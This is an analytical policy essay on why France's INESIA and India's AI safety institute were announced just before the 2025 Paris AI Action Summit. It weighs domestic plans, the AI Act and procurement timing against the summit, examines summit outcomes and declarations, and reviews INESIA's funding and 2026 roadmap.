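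It is doubtful whether CnAISDA belongs in the count with France and India, mainly because ministers announced the French and Indian institutes, whereas CnAISDA's standing with the Chinese government is unclear. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, wrote that it had government support, but no ministry seems to have claimed it. CnAISDA also does not test models itself, although some of its members do, and Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff or budget. These are weaker reasons to exclude it, since INESIA had no staff of its own either and India had not announced any tests of the most capable models.

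Its date is uncertain too. DigiChina described the website on 6 February, inside the 11-day window, so it was online by then. The launch event came after the window had closed, and an earlier website with the same Chinese name already existed in September 2024. Adding a third country would reduce the probability from 1 in 570 to about 1 in 13,700 if 6 February is used as its date. Using the date of the launch event or the earlier website would add nothing to the cluster before the summit, so the calculation is safer with two countries.

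## The case that they came from earlier plans and domestic needs

Both governments had been considering an institute for months before the last week of January 2025. The idea in France is older than the first AI summit, and India's IT ministry consulted companies and researchers about an institute in October 2024. Anyone who thinks the Paris summit was incidental can therefore cite a series of dated documents in each country that make the announcement look like a late step in ordinary administrative work.

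### France: from an evaluation centre to INESIA

By its own account, Institut Montaigne first made recommendations along these lines in April 2023, half a year before the Bletchley Park summit. Its January 2024 note, by Milo Rignell, proposed that the government create an AI evaluation centre in the first half of that year, which Parliament could later turn into an independent authority. Rignell wanted an existing organisation, rather than a new public body, to bring together expertise that was scattered across the state. He named LNE, ANSSI and Inria among the organisations with that expertise, and all three later became members of INESIA.

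Rignell's centre would have tested the most capable models, coordinated French work on technical standards, helped companies comply with the AI Act, and told the security and intelligence services about risks to national security. INESIA's missions a year later were similar. But Rignell urged haste partly because France was to host the next summit, so this plan, the earliest detailed one for a French institute, is evidence for both readings.

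In March 2024 the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, a group of experts advising the government, recommended in its report *AI* (2024) that France build up the capacity to evaluate AI systems. The experts argued that hospitals, police forces and recruiters needed to know whether a system was reliable before they used it, and that the AI Act would soon require developers of high-risk systems to have them assessed before selling them. They hoped that the Paris summit would lay the foundations for a World AI Organization and bring evaluation methods closer together internationally, but their argument for French testing capacity did not depend on the summit.

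The commission also warned against putting a single authority, "like a French 'AI Safety Office'", in charge of the AI Act. It thought this would weaken sector regulators, which would all have to deal with AI anyway. It preferred to leave supervision with them and give them shared testing resources. INESIA fits this advice well, since it supports the regulator without becoming one. It also matches the first of Rignell's two steps, but not the second. Neither match proves that the government followed the advice, but the main features of INESIA's design had been set out in writing ten months before the launch.

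President Macron made the idea public policy on 21 May 2024, when he announced plans at the Élysée for a national AI evaluation centre. According to DirectIndustry's *France’s Plans for AI Evaluation* (2024), he wanted it to become one of the largest in the world, "in line with the AI Act". The centre would also host a branch of the EU's AI Office and have links with the British and American institutes. The French government's press release the next day, *France 2030* (2024), was more cautious, listing a programme for evaluating advanced AI and a "grand challenge" for general-purpose systems, but no centre.

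A photograph published by Davies (2024) shows that Macron also joined the Seoul summit by video from the Élysée that day. The leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration, which the economy ministry later referred to, on the same day Macron announced the centre. The declaration can therefore hardly have given France the idea, although French officials had presumably seen drafts. It did give the government an international text to cite for something it already planned to do.

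LNE and Inria formalised their part of the plan in the same week. The notice of their agreement, LNE's *AI* (2024), dated 23 May, sets out three objectives:

- research into security risks and into methods for evaluating general-purpose models;
- new tests and testing facilities for companies and public administrations, with priority for uses covered by the AI Act;
- a regular international campaign to certify the performance of general-purpose models.

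The secretary of state for digital affairs, Marina Ferrari, attended the signing. Stéphane Jourdain, who headed a testing division at LNE, told DirectIndustry that he expected the two organisations to set up the structure by the summer.

INESIA launched only at the end of January 2025, with two more members, ANSSI and PEReN. Politics may explain part of the delay. France had three prime ministers between Macron's speech and the launch, and the SGDSN works under the prime minister. Guillaume Avrin, the national coordinator for AI, wrote in ActuIA in December that the country's financial troubles had plunged it into political uncertainty. François Bayrou became prime minister that month, so the launch came quite early in his government. A supporter of this reading could say that this explains the timing without the summit.

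Parliament's technology assessment office examined a report on the state and prospects of AI on 28 November, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 198* (2024). This shows that there was domestic interest in AI, but the government, not Parliament, created INESIA.

Inria's statement that the four members had worked together for over a year is more useful, because it means they were cooperating by early 2024, before the commission reported and before Macron spoke. Karteek Alahari, one of Inria's scientific managers for AI, gave a scientific reason for organising the work. He said new models were coming out every month and research teams around the world were studying how to evaluate them "but without an organized movement". An institute that coordinated this research would have been useful even without a summit in Paris.

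### A seat in the network before an institute

The organisers of the international network had allowed for founding members, such as France, that did not yet have an institute. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* reported that each member would send experts from its institute or an equivalent government-backed office.

It is unclear which body represented France in the network. NIST listed the member only as "France". Avrin inferred in ActuIA that a country in the network must have an institute, but he did not name the French one. LNE and Inria's joint programme is the most likely candidate, since CSIS had already suggested that the government might make it the official institute. Ministry officials could also have represented France.

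Whoever held it, the seat supports the case for earlier plans because it suggests that France was doing at least some of an institute's international work before it gave the institute a name. The ministry's phrase about playing "a full role" in the network, quoted by Campus France, also fits if France already had a smaller role. The January launch would then have been a formal step that gave foreign partners one name to deal with and the four French members a common direction.

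But this argument comes at a price, because France could have waited until March or June without losing its seat.

### The AI Act as a reason and as a date

The AI Act is the strongest domestic reason for INESIA because it recurs throughout the French plans. Rignell, the commission, Macron and the two laboratories all referred to it in the first five months of 2024, and Fabien Le Voyer of Inria did so after the launch. The need the Act created would have remained even if France had cancelled the summit.

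Jourdain explained this need to DirectIndustry. The Act sets requirements for AI systems but does not prescribe how to measure whether a system meets them. For physical products, such as household appliances, detailed standards specify how a laboratory should carry out a test. For AI, the laboratory first has to define the task, find representative data, have people label the data correctly, and choose a measure of success. If Europe decided, for example, that software for sorting job applications must not discriminate by country of birth, LNE could add that criterion to its evaluation, but somebody would have to develop the test.

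The Act was also likely to change what customers asked for. Jourdain said customers usually wanted to know whether a product worked well and often overlooked ethical questions. Without a legal obligation, LNE could not insist on testing a product's safety. The Act would create such obligations, so a national programme for developing and sharing methods was a sensible response. This also explains why INESIA's field is so wide.

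The Act is a much weaker explanation for the launch date. The provisions that took effect two days after the launch banned certain uses of AI and required organisations to train their staff. They did not include the requirements for high-risk systems, for which INESIA was to develop methods. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission had expected the standards for such systems to be needed in 2026, so a government preparing for them could have launched its institute in the spring or summer of 2025. The government had no legal deadline to meet, though it may have liked the symbolism of early February.

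### India: a pillar, a consultation and eight projects

India's shorter series of documents starts on 7 March 2024, when the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission with its "Safe and Trusted" pillar. The ministry said the pillar would include Indian tools, self-assessment checklists for developers, and guidelines, but did not mention an institute. In August the Carnegie Endowment (2024) asked whether India should have one and cited the pillar as a sign that the government considered AI safety important. By then the government's programme already had an obvious place for an institute.

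MeitY took up the question in the autumn. On 4 October the Digital Empowerment Foundation, a non-profit in New Delhi, sent its consultation answers to Abhishek Singh, head of the IndiaAI Mission, in *Inputs for the Discussion towards AI Safety Institute’s Stakeholder Consultation* (2024). Singh chaired a meeting on the institute three days later. OdishaBytes' *Indian Govt Mulls Setting Up An Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* relays a report by the *Hindustan Times*, which spoke to six people familiar with the matter.

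The ministry had sent questions to companies such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to industry associations, several IITs, consultancies and civil society groups. It asked what the institute should aim for, how to organise it, who its partners should be, and how it could develop safety tools suited to India's "unique challenges". The same questions appear as headings in the foundation's submission, which confirms this part of the newspaper's account. The government apparently wanted an institute that would help set standards and guidelines without regulating companies or holding back innovation.

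Much was still undecided at this stage. The Digital Empowerment Foundation asked that civil society groups get at least 20% of the seats and that every new AI tool require clearance from a safety committee with an outside member. The ministry's January announcement included neither proposal.

Another proposal came much closer to the final design. On 22 October, *India's AI Safety Institute* (Sahiba, 2024) recommended a hub-and-spoke structure, with start-ups, companies, universities, civil society groups and government bodies as the spokes. Sahiba expected the institute to belong to the "Safe and Trusted" pillar and wanted it to study harms specific to India's social, linguistic and cultural conditions. Three months later, the minister announced an institute with all these features.

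Jameela Sahiba worked at The Dialogue, a think tank that seems to have been among the organisations consulted, so she may have been repeating ideas that officials had already put forward. Either way, the design was circulating long before the Paris summit. Her article does give international reasons for an institute, but they concern India's wish for influence over AI safety in general and do not depend on the summit. She thought that India could have the first such institute in the Global South and act as a bridge between rich and developing countries. She also pointed out that India had joined the separate ministers' statement in Seoul.

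Public signs of the plan continued into the winter. Mondaq's *India’s AI Safety Institute* describes a round table on the institute's role held by the firm Ikigai Law. In November, Security Today's *Indian Govt to launch National AI Safety Institute soon* reported that the October meeting had also covered the budget. Inc42's *Working On A Mechanism To Evaluate Safety Of AI* reported that the ministry's most senior official said the ministry was working on a way to evaluate the safety of AI. A consultation on 14 November, reported in SMEStreet's *UNESCO, MeitY Host AI Ethics Consultation in New Delhi*, dealt with UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, so it is not a sign of the plan.

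The most informative document is *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's reply to Parliament, dated 20 December. Derek O'Brien, a member of the upper house, had asked whether the institute would advise rather than regulate, and whether the government had decided how to choose the institute's members. The junior minister, Jitin Prasada, answered neither question. He wrote that the ministry had consulted on the institute's framework, scope and operating model, and he described the rest of the IndiaAI Mission at length.

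An annex to Prasada's reply lists eight projects that the ministry had selected under the "Safe and Trusted" pillar. The ministry presented the same eight with the institute six weeks later, but in December Prasada did not connect them with an institute. The ministry had meanwhile extended the programme with a second call for projects, which IndiaAI dates to 10 December. By January the ministry needed only a name and an organisational plan to turn this work into an institute.

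This is good evidence that the summit did not cause India to create its institute. The ministry had its own programme, had asked outsiders how to organise an institute, and had already chosen the research. However, Prasada's reply shows how little the ministry was willing to say about the institute shortly before the announcement, and the announcement left most of the same questions open. Something led the ministry to announce the institute before it had a director or a budget to present.

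### The processor tender and DeepSeek

The processor tender could explain when India announced its institute. The ministry had stopped accepting bids on 28 November, and by the day of the press event the procurement had been running for more than five months. The institute could simply be announced at the same time.

The other possible explanation is the release of DeepSeek's R1 model on 20 January, ten days before the event. On this view, the model's success put the Indian government under pressure to show that it had its own AI policy, and Vaishnaw responded by presenting everything the IndiaAI Mission had ready or nearly ready. This would explain why he included an unfinished institute with processors, applications and plans for an Indian model. The press release's headline and the minister's answers about DeepSeek fit this account.

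Most of the event was already being prepared before R1 came out. The tender was almost complete, and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology had told Parliament in December that it had held several rounds of consultations on building Indian models. DeepSeek probably affected what the minister and the journalists emphasised. It may also have persuaded the ministry to add the institute to the programme, but no Indian official seems to have said so, and the tender alone is enough to explain the date.

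DeepSeek is even less likely to have mattered in France. Alahari mentioned it in his interview with Inria, chiefly as evidence that developers could build powerful models with modest resources. He also noted that it removed information about the Tiananmen Square protests, and saw this as a reason for more research and public education. Neither he nor Le Voyer linked it to the launch of INESIA.

### Why that week

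Long preparation explains why each country got an institute, but not why both announced one in the same week. France announced INESIA 255 days after Macron's speech, and India announced its institute 115 days after the consultation meeting. Either government could have made its announcement a month earlier or later without anyone noticing.

The preparation does make the coincidence less striking. The probability of 1 in 570 assumed that each government could have made its announcement on any day after the Seoul summit. India's ministry was still describing its institute only as the subject of a consultation on 20 December. If it could not have announced the institute before 21 December, it had 51 days left until the summit, and the chance of an announcement in the last 11 was 11/51, or about 22%, compared with 4.2% before. Applying the same starting date to France gives a joint probability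 of

(11/51)² ≈ 0.047,

or about 1 in 21. The starting date is a guess, particularly for France, where no comparable document shows how far the work had advanced. The calculation also leaves out the possibility of waiting until after the summit, which would make the coincidence less likely again. But a coincidence of 1 in 21 is much easier to accept than one of 1 in 570.

There is also direct evidence that the summit served as a deadline in France. When DirectIndustry asked Jourdain about the timetable in May 2024, he mentioned the summit planned for February 2025 and said, "We need to have made some progress by then". His remark shows that one of INESIA's future members was planning its work around the summit eight months in advance. It does not prove that the government chose 31 January because of the summit, since he worked for a laboratory rather than a ministry, was talking about how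 to organise the first evaluations, and expected the structure itself to exist by the summer. Once the summer had passed without a new structure, the summit was the next date on his timetable.

Of the three claims about the summit, the claim that it caused the institute is the weakest in France. The AI Act and the agreement between LNE and Inria would very probably have led to a national evaluation centre without the summit. It is less certain that the SGDSN would have been one of the centre's directing bodies, or that the centre would have presented itself as the counterpart of foreign safety institutes. The summit series as a whole may have had some influence on both. The summit probably does explain the date. The change of government can explain why INESIA did not come earlier, but the summit is the best available explanation for why it did not come later. The claim about publicity also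 holds, since the government and INESIA's members used the institute in their summit programme.

In India, the claim that the summit caused the institute fails, because the ministry's plans had domestic origins and were well advanced by October. There is also no direct evidence that the summit determined the date of the announcement. The tender explains the day of the press event, but not why the ministry included an institute that was not ready. It may have done so because the summit was approaching, because of DeepSeek, or because the press was already there. Even the claim about publicity is weak, since the ministry said so little in Paris about its institute.

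## Whether the Paris summit counted the institutes among its results

The documents from the Paris summit give little support to the idea that France and India created their institutes for it. A government that had done so would probably want to publicize its institute there. The French government did include INESIA in a file on its AI strategy four days before the summit opened. But the final statement mentions neither institute, and when two French officials told parliament what the summit would achieve or had achieved, neither listed INESIA.

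### What the hosts wanted to show

The summit had five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Bruno Fuchs, chair of the foreign affairs committee, listed them at a hearing on 5 February, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025). Britain had focused the Bletchley Park summit on the risks of the most capable models. In Paris, these risks were part of the trust theme, alongside subjects such as how well language models work in French.

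Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy, told the deputies that she wanted to make AI more concrete by showing how people use it in health, industry, climate policy and education. She also stated an economic aim, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI.

The largest figure announced at the summit served this second aim. At the end of the first day, Macron (2025), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, announced €109 billion of private investment in France over the coming years, much of it for data centres. He offered investors 35 sites, plentiful nuclear electricity and faster permits, and answered the American slogan "drill, baby, drill" with "plug, baby, plug". Chappaz later told the same committee that €50 billion of the total came from a partnership with the United Arab Emirates, and that other projects came from companies such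 as Brookfield of Canada and Fluidstack of Britain. These were pledges by private investors, and Arnaud Le Gall, a left-wing deputy, objected that they left the state only a small part.

The main new organisation was Current AI, a foundation that pays for open data and tools in the public interest. Chappaz put its initial funding at €400 million, while *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*, by the British technology trade body techUK, gives $400 million. Fuchs had mentioned €2.5 billion over five years. The French presidency announced the partnership behind the foundation separately on 11 February, and the *Brief of Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, by Sorbonne University's AI centre, SCAI, lists that announcement among the presidency's summit publications. France also launched a coalition for sustainable AI, which had 91 partners according to techUK. INESIA had no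 stated budget and no new staff, so it would have looked modest beside any of these.

### Where the institutes appear

Bouverot spoke to the committee five days after the launch of INESIA and did not mention it. She said that the summit would announce two concrete initiatives, the foundation and the coalition. Three of the deputies' questions gave her and the other speakers an opportunity to bring up the institute. Céline Calvez asked what concrete conclusion she hoped for, and Bouverot answered that the summit's purpose was too broad to reduce to one point. Christelle D'Intorni asked how France would protect itself against foreign interference through AI. Jean-Paul Lecoq asked whether AI had anything like the ethics committee that had restrained research on cloning, and Google's representative in France referred him to the national ethics committee. If the hosts had wanted to showcase INESIA,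 they would very likely have mentioned it in response to at least one of these questions.

INESIA's most prominent mention came the next day, in the file of the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle. Prime Minister Bayrou mentioned it at the end of a passage about "taming" AI, after education, the trade unions and the "AI cafés", a series of public discussions. The main text describes it in the last chapter, under a heading about building trustworthy AI, next to the work of the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. A box there lists systemic risks to national security first among the institute's three fields of work. The box also lists the members of the international network twice, first with the United States and then without it. This may be just an editing mistake, or the drafters may have been unsure whether the new American administration would stay in the network.

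In this file, the government presented INESIA as part of its national strategy and did not credit it to the summit. It treated the summit as a separate occasion, at which the president would make further announcements.

On 10 February the French government published a list of ten "grands livrables", or major deliverables. The list covers only the "Convergence IA" challenges, for which a jury had chosen 35 projects from more than 100 applications, so INESIA's absence from it proves little. The list is a better sign of what the organisers meant by safety. Under a heading about "safer" and "more responsible" French AI, they put the ranking of AI security, the comparison of energy use, an unfinished tool for detecting deepfakes, and a system for translating sign language. The annex also includes CivicDataLab, apparently the same Indian organisation that was building an auditing tool for India's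 institute. It is listed for a flood-planning system used in the state of Assam, with no mention of its auditing work.

Macron did not mention either institute, or safety at all, in his speech that evening. But he was speaking largely to investors and company founders, and said he would discuss regulation with the other heads of state the next day. The omission is therefore better evidence of what he thought would attract investment than of his view of the institutes.

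India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, used the summit to announce that India would host the next one. *Prime Minister co-chairs AI Action Summit in Paris* (Embassy of India, Paris, 2025) summarises his remarks on India's own programme. The summary covers the country's digital public services, the IndiaAI Mission and the language model that India was building, but not the institute. NDTV's *We are in dawn of AI age* (2025) quotes him as saying that India led in "techno-legal solutions on data privacy". Twelve days earlier, the IT minister had used "techno-legal" to describe the institute's method, but Modi applied the term to data privacy.

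*Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, issued jointly by the French and Indian officials Verdier and Singh, reports on a working group they had chaired together for seven months before the summit. The group comprised 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. Safety frameworks were one subject among many, along with technical standards and ethics guidelines.

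The Indian chairman was Abhishek Singh, who had led the consultation on India's institute in October 2024, so he was preparing the Paris summit and planning the institute at about the same time. This is the closest known link between the two, and it suggests the ministry was unlikely to have forgotten about the summit when it chose its date. But Singh was well placed to present the institute as a contribution to the summit, and there is no sign that he did.

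Chappaz's hearing on 18 March is the clearest evidence for France, because she had launched INESIA and by then knew how the summit had gone. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025) shows that her opening statement listed three results: a joint declaration, Current AI and the coalition. INESIA came up only when D'Intorni asked what resources it would have and whether it would end up as a small observatory with no influence. Chappaz replied that the government had created it "on the eve" of the summit by pooling existing bodies, which avoided the cost of a new one, but she gave no budget. She later mentioned INESIA again, along with the state's service against foreign digital interference, as a source of expertise on the criminal use of AI.

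Chappaz's phrase "on the eve" is the closest a minister came to connecting INESIA with the summit. She used it while explaining the institute's design, so it may refer only to the date.

| Document or speech | Date (2025) | Institute named | Place or neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouverot's hearing (Assemblée nationale) | 5 February | Neither | Her two initiatives are the foundation and the coalition |
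| AI strategy file (Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle) | 6 February | INESIA | In the editorial, after the AI cafés; in the last chapter, under trustworthy AI |
| Ten "grands livrables" (French government) | 10 February | Neither | Results of the "Convergence IA" challenges |
| Closing speech of the first day (Macron) | 10 February | Neither | Investment, energy, training and faster permits |
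| Modi on India's programme (Embassy of India, Paris) | 11 February | Neither | IndiaAI Mission and an Indian language model |
| Final statement | 11 February | Neither | One paragraph on trust and safety |
| Chappaz's hearing (Assemblée nationale) | 18 March | INESIA | In two answers to deputies, but not in her list of results |

The international network was not much more visible. Its members had planned their joint testing with the Paris summit in mind, but the final statement does not mention the testing, and neither did Macron on the first day or Chappaz in March. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* lists safety institutes among the groups that made contacts and launched initiatives around the summit. The institutes' staff came to Paris, but they worked mostly outside the leaders' programme.

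### What the final statement says about safety

The English text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists six priorities that the signatories agreed on: wider access to AI; AI that is, among other things, open, ethical, safe and trustworthy; innovation without excessive market concentration; good effects on work; sustainability; and international cooperation. "Safe" is one of seven adjectives in the second priority.

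A short paragraph also covers safety. In it, the signatories state that people can benefit from AI only if "Trust and Safety" advance. They praise the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits for their part in international cooperation and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. They also promise to keep working on transparency and on the risks of AI to "information integrity", which mainly means false or manipulated content.

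This is much less than the leaders had agreed in Seoul nine months earlier. The Paris text does not mention safety institutes, the international network, the testing of models, or the dangers of the most capable systems. It also does not record whether the earlier promises were kept. In Seoul, 16 AI companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, so the summit was the obvious place to check whether they had.

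The declaration omitted the institutes even though it mentioned other new bodies. Its signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency, and called for a network of observatories on AI and jobs. A footnote in the French version, Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), lists the nine founding members of the public-interest AI platform, including France and India.

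Timing is a slightly better excuse for the omission. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a note to the member states, shows that a revised text was already circulating on 7 February. That was only a week after the two announcements, which left little time to add a sentence to a text that dozens of governments had to accept. But the drafters could have repeated the Seoul leaders' support for safety institutes, which most of the network's members had already accepted, without naming INESIA or the Indian institute.

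### The American and British refusals

The published list of signatories has 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission, although eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* counts 61 nations. China and India signed, but the United States and the UK, which had founded the first safety institutes, did not. The other eight founding members of the international network of institutes all signed, although the statement did not mention the network.

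The two governments had nearly opposite reasons. The British objection was that the text was too weak. A government spokesperson said that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. This complaint was probably more about dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks than about military AI, because the UK had already accepted a limit to civilian uses at the earlier summits. The French version of the declaration says that the same limit applies.

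The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about the opportunities of AI, not its safety, and warned that too much regulation could destroy the industry. His criticism applies better to the EU's laws than to the summit's statement, which his government declined to sign and which contains little that would regulate anybody. The American government may also have disliked the statement's emphasis on inclusion and international governance, which it covers in far more detail than safety.

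Laetitia Saint-Paul, the French politician who chaired the March hearing, had her own interpretation. She thought the United States wanted to keep its lead at any cost and the UK wanted room to catch up. Chappaz pointed out that the UK had taken a large part in the preparations, and she still hoped to win it over. She did not respond to the British point about national security, although she could have cited INESIA's work on the subject. If France had created the institute partly to reassure governments like Britain's, she could also have said so then.

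### For and against the new emphasis

The organisers defended the broader agenda mainly on grounds of fairness. The AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* describes working groups with more than 700 participants and a consultation of 800 companies and civil society organisations. People around the world had told the organisers that they did not want to be "passive consumers" of AI and wanted a say in its design and governance. The United Nations has likewise warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots", in which a few companies and countries race ahead with record investments.

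There is a serious argument for a summit about more than safety. Most countries have no company that trains the most capable models, and a summit about the dangers of such models gives them little to do except listen. They do have workers whose jobs may change, languages that the models handle badly, and public services that could use the technology. Participants came to Paris from more than 100 countries, far more than had agreed to the declaration at Bletchley Park. A defender of the broader agenda could add that safety testing no longer needed a leaders' summit, since the institutes' experts could meet through their own network.

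The organisers also wanted to change how people imagined AI. Both the press kit and Bouverot described this as a move from science fiction to reality. Modi made a related point when he said that some people worried about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, but that only humans held the key to their own future (Modi (2025)). He said a sense of responsibility should guide them.

Critics thought the summit had neglected the most serious dangers just as models were improving quickly. In a statement on the last day, Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, called it a missed opportunity and asked for more attention to security risks. The summit also had new evidence to discuss in the *International AI Safety Report*, the scientific review that the UK had commissioned from Yoshua Bengio, which had come out on 29 January. techUK put the report first among the summit's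 four main outcomes, ahead of Current AI, the coalition and the declaration.

The report appeared twelve days before the summit opened and two days before INESIA did, yet techUK still treated it as an outcome of the summit. INESIA's early date therefore would not necessarily have stopped people from crediting it to the summit too, if they thought it belonged there.

The critics have a stronger case about the final statement than about the agenda as a whole. A summit can discuss jobs, energy and access without dropping model testing. The Seoul Declaration covered safety, innovation and inclusion and still mentioned the institutes. At the March hearing, Chappaz said that the Paris summit had kept safety central to the discussion even though "safety" was not in its title. The side events give her claim some support, but the final statement, which her government negotiated, does not.

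### Why announce a safety institute before this summit?

It seems odd that the hosts announced safety institutes days before a summit that gave safety so little attention. One explanation is that France was fulfilling a commitment it made in Seoul, since the economy ministry cited the Seoul Declaration when it launched INESIA. But if France had felt bound by the declaration, it would probably have reported that it had kept its commitment, most naturally in the paragraph of the Paris statement that praises the Seoul summit. The explanation hardly works for India, which was not a party to the declaration.

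Another possibility is that the institutes were meant to deflect expected criticism for turning a safety summit into an investment fair, though there is little evidence that anyone used them this way. That motive would explain why Chappaz brought up INESIA only in reply to questions about risks. But such a defence is most useful when critics are present, and neither Bouverot, six days before Vance's speech, nor Macron, the evening before it, used the institute like this. Modi and his officials seem to have made no use of India's either.

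The documents better support a third explanation, that the governments saw no contradiction because they understood safety as a condition for adoption. Bayrou and Chappaz both justified INESIA on the grounds that people and companies won't use AI they don't trust, and that an institute that tests AI helps create that trust. The Paris signatories made the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety", and the name of the "Safe and Trusted" pillar, which includes India's institute, also links the two. This explanation also fits the work both countries planned, such as rankings of French-language models and tools for detecting bias.

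Neither government discussed a difficulty with this view of safety: an institute that exists to build trust is under some pressure to find products trustworthy. The British and American institutes began with the opposite question, whether a new model might be too dangerous to release without further safeguards. The two aims conflict only when test results are bad, because the institute then has to decide whether to publish something that will make people trust AI less. The French and Indian announcements gave no rule for this decision. The trust explanation also leaves out part of INESIA's purpose, because the SGDSN's interest in threats to the state has little to do with persuading hospitals or small companies to buy software.

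None of these explanations accounts for INESIA's absence from the list of results. If safety meant trust, and trust was one of the summit's five themes, the institute should have been an ideal result to present. The most likely reason for its absence is administrative. The SGDSN and the DGE directed INESIA, and it appeared in the prime minister's strategy file, while Macron's envoy and the foreign ministry were in charge of the summit. The summit's main announcements were projects that other countries, companies or foundations could join, which they could not do with a grouping of four French public bodies. Even Chappaz, who worked on both the national strategy and the summit, mentioned INESIA only when answering questions about national policy.

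This weakens the claim that France created INESIA to present it in Paris, but it is compatible with the more modest claim about the date. Officials could have hurried to finish the institute before the summit even if the president then talked about €109 billion in investment instead.

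## What the two institutes had become by the end of 2026

By autumn 2026, INESIA had a two-year work plan, dedicated funding and a security project in progress. The Indian government had taken on more research projects on safe AI, but an IndiaAI Mission official still spoke of the institute's formal constitution as a future step. If France and India had announced their institutes only for the Paris summit, they would have had little reason to fund them or look for people to run them afterwards. Still, this evidence is hard to interpret, because governments are often slow to deliver things they sincerely want, and research can continue under an institute that exists only in name.

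### A slow first year in France

On 26 March 2025, eight weeks after launching INESIA, Clara Chappaz answered questions about cybersecurity and AI from the French parliament's defence committee for about an hour and a half. The subject is close to the institute's purpose, but she never mentioned INESIA (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 55*, 2025). She warned that attackers could poison the data developers use to train their models. She also praised ANSSI and Viginum, the state's service against foreign digital interference, and described the work of AMIAD, the armed forces ministry's AI agency.

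Chappaz did not mention INESIA at the hearing, which suggests that the institute was not yet part of how the government described its defences against misuse of AI. It doesn't show that she had abandoned the institute, since no deputy asked about it and she had discussed it with another committee the week before.

The hearing also shows how few resources INESIA had. AMIAD employed 130 experts and planned to have 250 by the end of the year, and one deputy put its budget at €300 million a year. INESIA had no staff of its own and relied on its four members, which had other duties. Chappaz told the deputies that ANSSI had a third as many staff as its German counterpart. New EU rules on cybersecurity were about to cover 15,000 French organisations, up from 500, and ANSSI would have to help them comply. An agency in that position could easily put off work for a joint institute, even if everyone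 involved supported it.

In November 2025 the Cour des comptes put INESIA's share of the France 2030 investment plan at €36 million. By 30 June 2025, five months after the institute's launch, the government had neither paid out any of this money nor bound itself to pay it.

The government had also not yet chosen an operator, the organisation that runs a France 2030 scheme and distributes its money. Bpifrance, the public investment bank, usually did this for other schemes. INESIA could not do it itself because it had no legal personality, which probably made it harder to start spending.

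INESIA was one of seven schemes for embedded, energy-saving and trustworthy AI, and had €36 million of their €221 million total budget. By the end of June 2025 the government had committed the full budgets of the other six. But INESIA was much younger, so the time each scheme took to reach its first commitment is a fairer comparison. The table uses the auditors' dates, except that it corrects the first commitment to embedded AI from May 2003, evidently a misprint, to May 2023.

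| Scheme | Budget (€ million) | First announced | First commitment | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test facilities for four sectors | 7.4 | November 2021 | July 2023 | 20 |
| Call for projects on embedded AI | 65.6 | November 2021 | May 2023 | 18 |
| Research facilities for edge computing | 24.9 | November 2021 | December 2022 | 13 |
| European microelectronics project | 50.0 | 2022 | July 2023 | 7–18 |
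| DeepGreen, a platform for embedded AI | 18.4 | April 2023 | November 2023 | 7 |
| Energy-saving AI for local authorities | 18.7 | June 2023 | July 2023 | 1 |
| INESIA | 36.0 | January 2025 | None by 30 June 2025 | More than 5 |

Of the older schemes, only the one for local authorities had made its first commitment within five months, so INESIA was not late in June 2025 by the standards of French AI policy. None of the older schemes was announced ten days before a leaders' summit, so INESIA's unspent budget is poor evidence that it was created because of the summit.

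The Cour des comptes asked the government to "concrétiser" INESIA, that is, to turn it into something real. In the same sentence, it asked the government to do the same for France's Paris summit commitments, which it listed separately from INESIA, and for the foundation Current AI. The auditors did their main investigation between March and May 2025 and approved the report in October, so they were judging the institute's first few months.

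The best evidence from 2025 that INESIA had led its members to do something together is SEPIA, a project on the security of AI products. ANSSI, one of the four members, started it that year, although it might have started a similar project anyway. Inria, another member, had led the development of the ranking of language models in French, but it presented the ranking at the summit, so much of that work must predate INESIA. In March Inria also agreed a partnership with Viginum on foreign digital interference, but it made that agreement directly, and Viginum was not a member of INESIA.

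### The roadmap for 2026 and 2027

INESIA published its first roadmap in February 2026, the month of the next AI summit, in Delhi. Anne Le Hénanff, France's new minister for AI, presented it as "un cap clair et ambitieux" (a clear and ambitious course). As a deputy, she had attended Chappaz's hearing before the defence committee and complained that three lines on AI were no longer enough in a national security review. *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* (2026), an article on the French technology news site LeMagIT, describes the roadmap's eleven projects, which fall into three groups, on regulation, systemic risks and performance, with a further strand of work that all three share.

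Four of the projects support regulation. INESIA's members are to supply testing tools to the 16 or more national authorities that enforce the AI Act in France. The DGE will hold quarterly meetings to update members on changes in how the Act applies. ANSSI and PEReN, with help from Viginum, are to build an open-source reference library for evaluating programs that try to detect AI-generated text, images, sound and video. Evaluation matters because a detector that often mistakes real photographs for fakes could do as much harm as having no detector.

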